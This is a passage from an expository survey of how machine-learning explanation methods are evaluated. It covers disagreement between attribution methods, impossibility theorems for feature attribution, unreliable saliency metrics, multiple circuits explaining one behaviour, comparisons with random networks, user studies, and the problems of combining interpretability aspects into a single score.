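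The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share four features score 0.8. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both lists. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets.

On the COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On sentences from news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels with almost no correlation (0.001). Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, can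 make methods look more consistent than they are. With only seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because they are faulty. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, whereas the other two methods divide credit for the current output among the features. A feature can therefore rank high by one measure and low by the other.

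Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction to 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose a version of SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may be the less faithful one. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and two suggested metrics such as faithfulness.

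*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. Agreement makes the results easier to use, but methods that agree can still mislead. If every method gave the nitro group and the amine a score of 0, the chemist still wouldn't know that either group was enough on its own.

Explanations can also conflict because the models differ. If two features nearly always occur together, retraining a model from a different starting point may make it depend on one instead of the other, with no loss of accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models and put every feature in order. A ranking that orders both features must therefore change with the model or be wrong for some models. The alternative is to leave the two features tied. The proof has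 been checked in Lean.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about what people can infer from attributions such as SHAP scores and integrated gradients. For example, suppose a chemist wants to know whether making a compound more fat-soluble would raise its predicted activity. Two models use only fat-solubility, and the baseline is 0.

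| Fat-solubility | Output of model P | Output of model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 (the chemist's compound) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Attribution for the compound | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Any method whose scores add up to the change from the baseline must give +0.4 for both models. But increasing the compound's fat-solubility raises P's output and lowers Q's. A chemist who sees only the attribution can't tell which model is in use.

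The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature must also get the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The model must come from a family flexible enough for its output to vary freely away from the case in question, as neural networks are. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.

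Under these conditions, for any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

For the chemist, sensitivity is the chance of concluding that the output falls when it does fall, and specificity is the chance of concluding that it rises when it does rise. Each is the lowest such chance across all the models in the family. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher total.

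A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and, as a separate task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

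These results undermine the common practice of treating a score near zero as evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values this way to conclude that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem shows that a value near zero can't establish this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

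Some questions escape the theorem. Attributions are reliable if the user knows that the model is linear, and plain gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. The user can also run the model again with altered inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, n random tests across a range of width δ will detect a change of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

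and will never report a change that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tests detect the change 92% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten features the researchers estimate about 20,000 tests. McCloskey and colleagues avoided much of this cost by using attributions to decide which atoms to change, then running the network on the altered molecules.

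### Testing the metrics

Without a correct explanation to compare against, researchers can't easily establish whether a metric is valid (measures what it is supposed to), but they can still test whether it is reliable (gives consistent results). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) borrowed this approach from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

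In one study, researchers trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its predictions on 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Two metrics were deletion tests, one removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the other the lowest-scoring. A third compared each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

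Which method did best depended on details that papers often leave unexplained. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradients multiplied by the input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best if the replacements were random colours. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the order of the methods reversed and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and removing these areas first destroys little of the information the network needs.

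Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranked the methods the same way from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. A method that scores best on average may therefore give a worse explanation than another method for a particular image. The study covered one network, so it shows only that these metrics can be unreliable.

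Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on more networks and datasets. They first made slight changes to an image or to a network's weights, which should not change how a metric ranks explanation methods. They then made destructive changes, which should lower the metric's scores. The table gives results for four metrics on ImageNet photographs. A result of 1 is ideal, and each range covers changes to the images and to the weights.

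| Metric | What it measures | Ranking unchanged after slight changes | Score lower after destructive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether scores match the effect of removing random groups of pixels | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Pixel-Flipping | How the output changes as high-scoring pixels go first | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Pointing Game | Whether the highest-scoring pixel is on the object | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 |
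| Complexity | How widely the scores are spread over the image | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 |

The metrics ranked only three explanation methods, so a random order would match the original in a third of positions on average. Faithfulness Correlation did no better than chance. Complexity kept its ranking perfectly, but it only measures how spread out an explanation is, not whether the explanation matches the model. The Pointing Game's results hardly changed when the researchers severely disrupted the network or the image, probably because a large object is easy to hit by chance. None of the ten metrics was close to ideal on the combined score, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.70.

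Hedström and colleagues advise against dropping faithfulness metrics in favour of steadier ones, because faithfulness metrics at least measure how the explanation relates to the model. They recommend using metrics from several categories.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside a network gives researchers more evidence than its inputs and outputs do, but that evidence may still fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network that learned XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and return 1 if either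 is true.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical step, such as "A or B", that matched its activity. Each circuit had 536 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on another input, as Mueller and colleagues did for the carried digit. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

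The ambiguity grew with network size. As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but nobody can search them exhaustively.

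The totals probably exaggerate how different the explanations are. The researchers counted the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection. But two different algorithms also passed the tests for the same network, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that different circuits can explain the same behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, any circuit that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict a network's output. The choice of circuit matters more when the goal is to remove a behaviour, because disabling one circuit may leave another that produces the same behaviour.

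### High scores on random networks

If an interpretability method gives good scores on a network that has learned nothing, those scores can't be evidence of what a trained network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found this problem with guided backpropagation, and later researchers found it with methods for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of both about equally well, and the automatic scores for how well descriptions fitted their features were also similar.

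A likely reason is that a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not training produced it. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper demonstrates a similar problem with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Although the randomised model had not learned to recognise sentiment, a simple classifier trained on its activity learned to tell positive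 film reviews from negative ones with some success.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and report how much better the trained network does. For classifiers like this one, the comparison removed some false findings and made others much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network to test whether that block matters. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, since a result can do so and still have several incompatible explanations.

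### Fixing the question first

The main reply to these results is that a test becomes well defined once researchers say what the explanation is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an evaluation should match the contribution a researcher claims, and Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task and then choose a method that addresses it directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. In the nitro and amine example, the three scores no longer conflict once the chemist says whether the aim is to repair this compound or to design the next one.

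Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 partly support this reply. Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks and contrasting inputs for their circuit benchmark, and the scores clearly separated good methods from random choice. In Chanin's audit of tests for sparse autoencoders, the concrete test of classifying text was more reliable than two tests of the vaguer idea that features should separate concepts cleanly.

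Even a precise measure can answer the wrong question for a particular user. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the effect of removing a component, which suits a chemist who wants to repair an existing compound but not one who is designing a new compound. Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree, so a lender who must state the real reasons for a refusal has to decide which of them, if either, meets the legal requirement.

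A precise question can also have many answers, as it did when Méloux and colleagues asked which circuits compute XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests narrowing the permitted explanations or testing the model with more varied interventions. For the nitro and amine model, removing both groups changes the output from 1 to 0, so the groups matter even though removing either one alone had no effect. Testing all four combinations of the two groups reveals the whole rule. With many groups, nobody can test every combination, so testers have to choose the ones that matter for the decision.

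## Tests with people and the problem of a single score

A deletion test can show that an explanation matches a model, but finding out whether the explanation helps chemists choose better compounds requires a test with chemists, or with people who can stand in for them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble the real use of an explanation, and researchers still use this classification.

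### Three levels of evaluation

| Level | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users on a real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations | Experts' time and careful design | The result may hold only for that task |
| Human-grounded: people, often without expertise, on a simplified task | Participants predict a model's output from an explanation | Recruiting, payment and ethical approval | The simplified task may leave out what matters in the real one |
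| Functionally grounded: a formula and no people | Software counts rules or deletes inputs | Computing time | The formula may not track anything users need |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose. For example, a tester might check whether students who get hints from a homework program do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want testers to compare the program's explanations with ones written by people, since the human explanations might help just as much.

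Human-grounded tests, such as the apartment-price experiments, are cheaper and let researchers control details such as time pressure. But the wrong explanations may score well in these tests. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites critics who argue that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that describe the model better.

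Functionally grounded tests can score thousands of explanations in the time it takes to run one experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the scoring formula. For instance, a developer who counts rules assumes that shorter lists help readers, but the experiments by Lage and others found clear evidence only that they help readers work faster. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept functionally grounded tests when a method is immature or an experiment with people would be unethical.

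Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed connecting the levels with a table that has real tasks as rows, methods as columns and the result of a real trial in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which tasks need similar explanations. But 20 tasks and 10 methods would require 200 trials. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers still often improve their scores on automatic metrics without checking whether those scores predict any benefit to users.

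### When simplified tasks and ratings mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a simplified task predicts the results of a more realistic one. In both experiments, participants saw 24 photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

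In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them could use the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
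| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task gave no sign that examples would help people catch the AI's errors. In the decision task, people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the worse design for catching them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

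They suspect that the prediction task requires more thought, because people can't predict the AI's decision without studying the explanation but can judge a meal without reading the explanation at all. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

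The decision task was still fairly artificial, with online participants, food photographs and a simulated AI. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, so the prediction task was misleading only about errors and preferences. But ratings have misled researchers elsewhere. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers to reviewers, in which most participants who saw highlighted text found it helpful. The explanations made people more confident, but their decisions were worse.

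Researchers still rely on such ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that short texts by GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol generally increased people's trust in visual explanations and their sense of understanding them. The study doesn't show whether those people would have made better decisions.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve leading conferences that introduced a method for explaining models. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched a much larger database. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify papers from three machine learning conferences, and its answers matched the researchers' in 22 of the 25 cases they checked. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted user studies in one branch of the field.

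| Source | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, from 2014 to 2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, over about a decade | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, from 2023 and 2024 | 11% |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 238 | 23% |

The 0.7% figure is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", then read the 253 papers they found and confirmed that 128 of them included a test with people. Their search left out "user study", a common name for such a test, and missed any experiment that the abstract didn't mention. They note that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true share would be only 7%.

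Tests with real users are rarer still. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. A third of the papers offered no evidence beyond selected examples. Some tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

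Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study.

### Why results travel badly

The results of even a well-run experiment may not hold in the next one. Examples helped people catch the AI's errors about food, but they had the opposite effect in the stock-trading task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). When that AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they saw examples than if they saw rules or lists of important features.

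Expertise is one reason for such differences. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 studies and attributed many contradictions to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. Doctors can often choose a treatment from the patient's data, so an explanation of one prediction may matter less to them than an account of how the model works overall. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested explanations on predictions of reoffending and of forest type. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, which they attributed to how much people knew about each subject. The trade publication DHInsights reports that clinicians resisted misleading AI explanations of skin conditions much better than people without medical knowledge did.

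Results also depend on the task and the interface. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people found the AI more useful with interactive explanations on two sets of criminal justice data but not on a set of biographies, and their performance didn't improve significantly on any of the three. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. The methods' maps were drawn in such different styles that they confused participants in the pilot, so the researcher redrew them all in one style. Otherwise, people might have rated the drawing style instead of the explanations. Participants with experience of explanation methods also preferred a different method from those without.

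The model's accuracy can change which explanation is best. When the food AI was right, people were right 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could be due to chance. If people's accuracy when the AI was right, and when it was wrong, stayed the same with other models, they would do better with examples when the AI was right 75% of the time (74.3% correct, against 72.8% with ingredients). They would do better with ingredients when it was right 95% of the time (79.4%, against 77.3% with examples). The two explanations would be equal at about 83%. In practice, people's behaviour would probably change with the model's accuracy too. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people were less confident in their decisions when they thought the model was inaccurate, except when the explanation listed important features.

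Studies also measure different things. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. An explanation that raises trust but lowers performance would count as a success in a study of trust and a failure in a study of performance.

### Adding the four aspects together

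A single score for interpretability would be most convincing if models that did well on one aspect usually did well on the others. In fact, the aspects often come apart:

- **Transparency:** the pneumonia model showed clearly that it treated asthma as protective, which gave doctors a reason to reject its advice.
- **Justification:** a machine-checked proof gives people excellent grounds to accept a theorem, even if nobody knows how the AI found it.
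- **Informativeness:** Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, and so adds nothing to the diagnosis.
- **Uncertainty estimation:** a model that detects a harmless quirk shared by one research programme's mutagenic compounds can be perfectly calibrated on that programme's compounds.

The 2020 review that listed the four aspects warns that uncertainty estimates don't necessarily prevent a model from being right for the wrong reasons, or confidently wrong, and suggests adding transparency or justification. According to the review, no existing method covered all four aspects, and researchers would probably rely for some time on "jury" approaches, which combine several methods.

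For the compound with a score of 0.87, a jury might include an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, an attribution method to highlight atoms and a search for altered compounds with lower scores. If the ensemble's uncertainty is low but the highlighted atoms make no chemical sense, the chemist has a warning that the ensemble alone would not have given. A jury of several attribution methods is less useful, because their results can agree and still be wrong.

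Suppose testers nevertheless score two systems from 0 to 1 on each aspect and take a weighted average.

| | Transparency | Justification | Informativeness | Uncertainty estimation | Equal weights | 0.4 on transparency, 0.2 on each other aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.62 |
| System B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.52 |

B scores higher when each of the four aspects has a weight of 0.25. Raising transparency's weight only slightly, to just above 0.28, puts A ahead if the other three aspects share the rest equally. The correct weight depends on what the user wants, so no experiment can find it.

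Even with equal weights, the result depends on how testers scale each score. Suppose they measured informativeness as a share of the largest possible improvement in decisions. If they assumed a maximum twice as large, the scores of 0.3 and 0.6 would become 0.15 and 0.30, and A would have the higher overall score, 0.513 to 0.500.

Stefanowski describes a way to choose between counterfactual explanations without asking users for weights. Software runs several methods and discards any explanation if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If too many remain, it picks the one closest to an ideal point. Neither A nor B would be discarded, since each is better than the other on some aspect. The choice between them would then depend on the ideal point, so someone has to choose an ideal instead of weights. B is closer if the ideal is a perfect score on every aspect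 (a distance of 0.91 against 1.01), but A is closer if the ideal combines the best scores that either system achieved (0.44 against 0.60).

### Other lists of aspects

The four aspects are also only one way to divide interpretability. Luo and colleagues reviewed explanations of language-processing models and condensed the literature into a different set of four.

| Aspect | Meaning | Nearest aspect in the 2020 list |
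|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its decision | Transparency |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | None |
| Comprehensibility | The intended reader can understand the explanation | Transparency, in part |
| Trustworthiness | Users trust the explanation | None, since justification concerns whether they should |

Informativeness and uncertainty estimation have no counterpart in Luo and colleagues' list. The lists differ partly because Luo and colleagues describe qualities of an explanation, while the 2020 review describes what a chemist might want from a model. Adding scores can be dangerous because people's trust in an explanation would raise its average even if the explanation were unfaithful. Luo and colleagues note that this combination of trust and unfaithfulness could be the worst case, because it makes inaccurate or biased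 predictions convincing.

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of explanations. Transparency roughly corresponds to two of them, correctness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it covers enough of what the model does). Uncertainty estimation corresponds to a third, confidence, which can apply to the explanation as well as the prediction. Some properties conflict. For example, a more complete explanation is usually less compact.

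Choosing different items to score can change which system wins, even when every item has equal weight. If testers split transparency into correctness and completeness, and system A scores 0.9 on both while system B scores 0.3 on both, the average of the five scores is 0.62 for A and 0.52 for B. The split has the same effect as giving transparency a weight of 0.4, although neither system has changed and nobody has decided that transparency matters more.

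### A profile or one number

Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for as many properties as possible. Readers can then see that A explains its workings well but gives weak grounds for accepting its answers, which an average of 0.55 hides. They can also weight the scores to suit their own tasks. However, most papers in the review that introduced a method and measured its explanations covered only one or two of the twelve properties, so most of the scores would be missing.

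A single score is useful in practice. A hospital has to choose one system to buy, and a training algorithm needs a single objective to improve. When each aspect is scored separately, a company can advertise whichever score looks best. People who compare systems on separate scores also weigh the aspects, often without saying how, whereas anyone can challenge a published formula for combining them.

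A single number is easiest to defend when a specific task determines what counts. In the earlier payoff example, the chemist could compare the average payoff with each system without weighting the aspects. But that number applies only to the chemist's decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore reject a universal benchmark and ask researchers to name the task, the users and the standard of success. They would accept automatic metrics in place of people once experiments show that the metrics predict performance on that task.

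Buyers can also use a profile to set a minimum score for each aspect before they compare totals. If a hospital required at least 0.5 on every aspect, A would fail on justification and informativeness, and B would fail on transparency.
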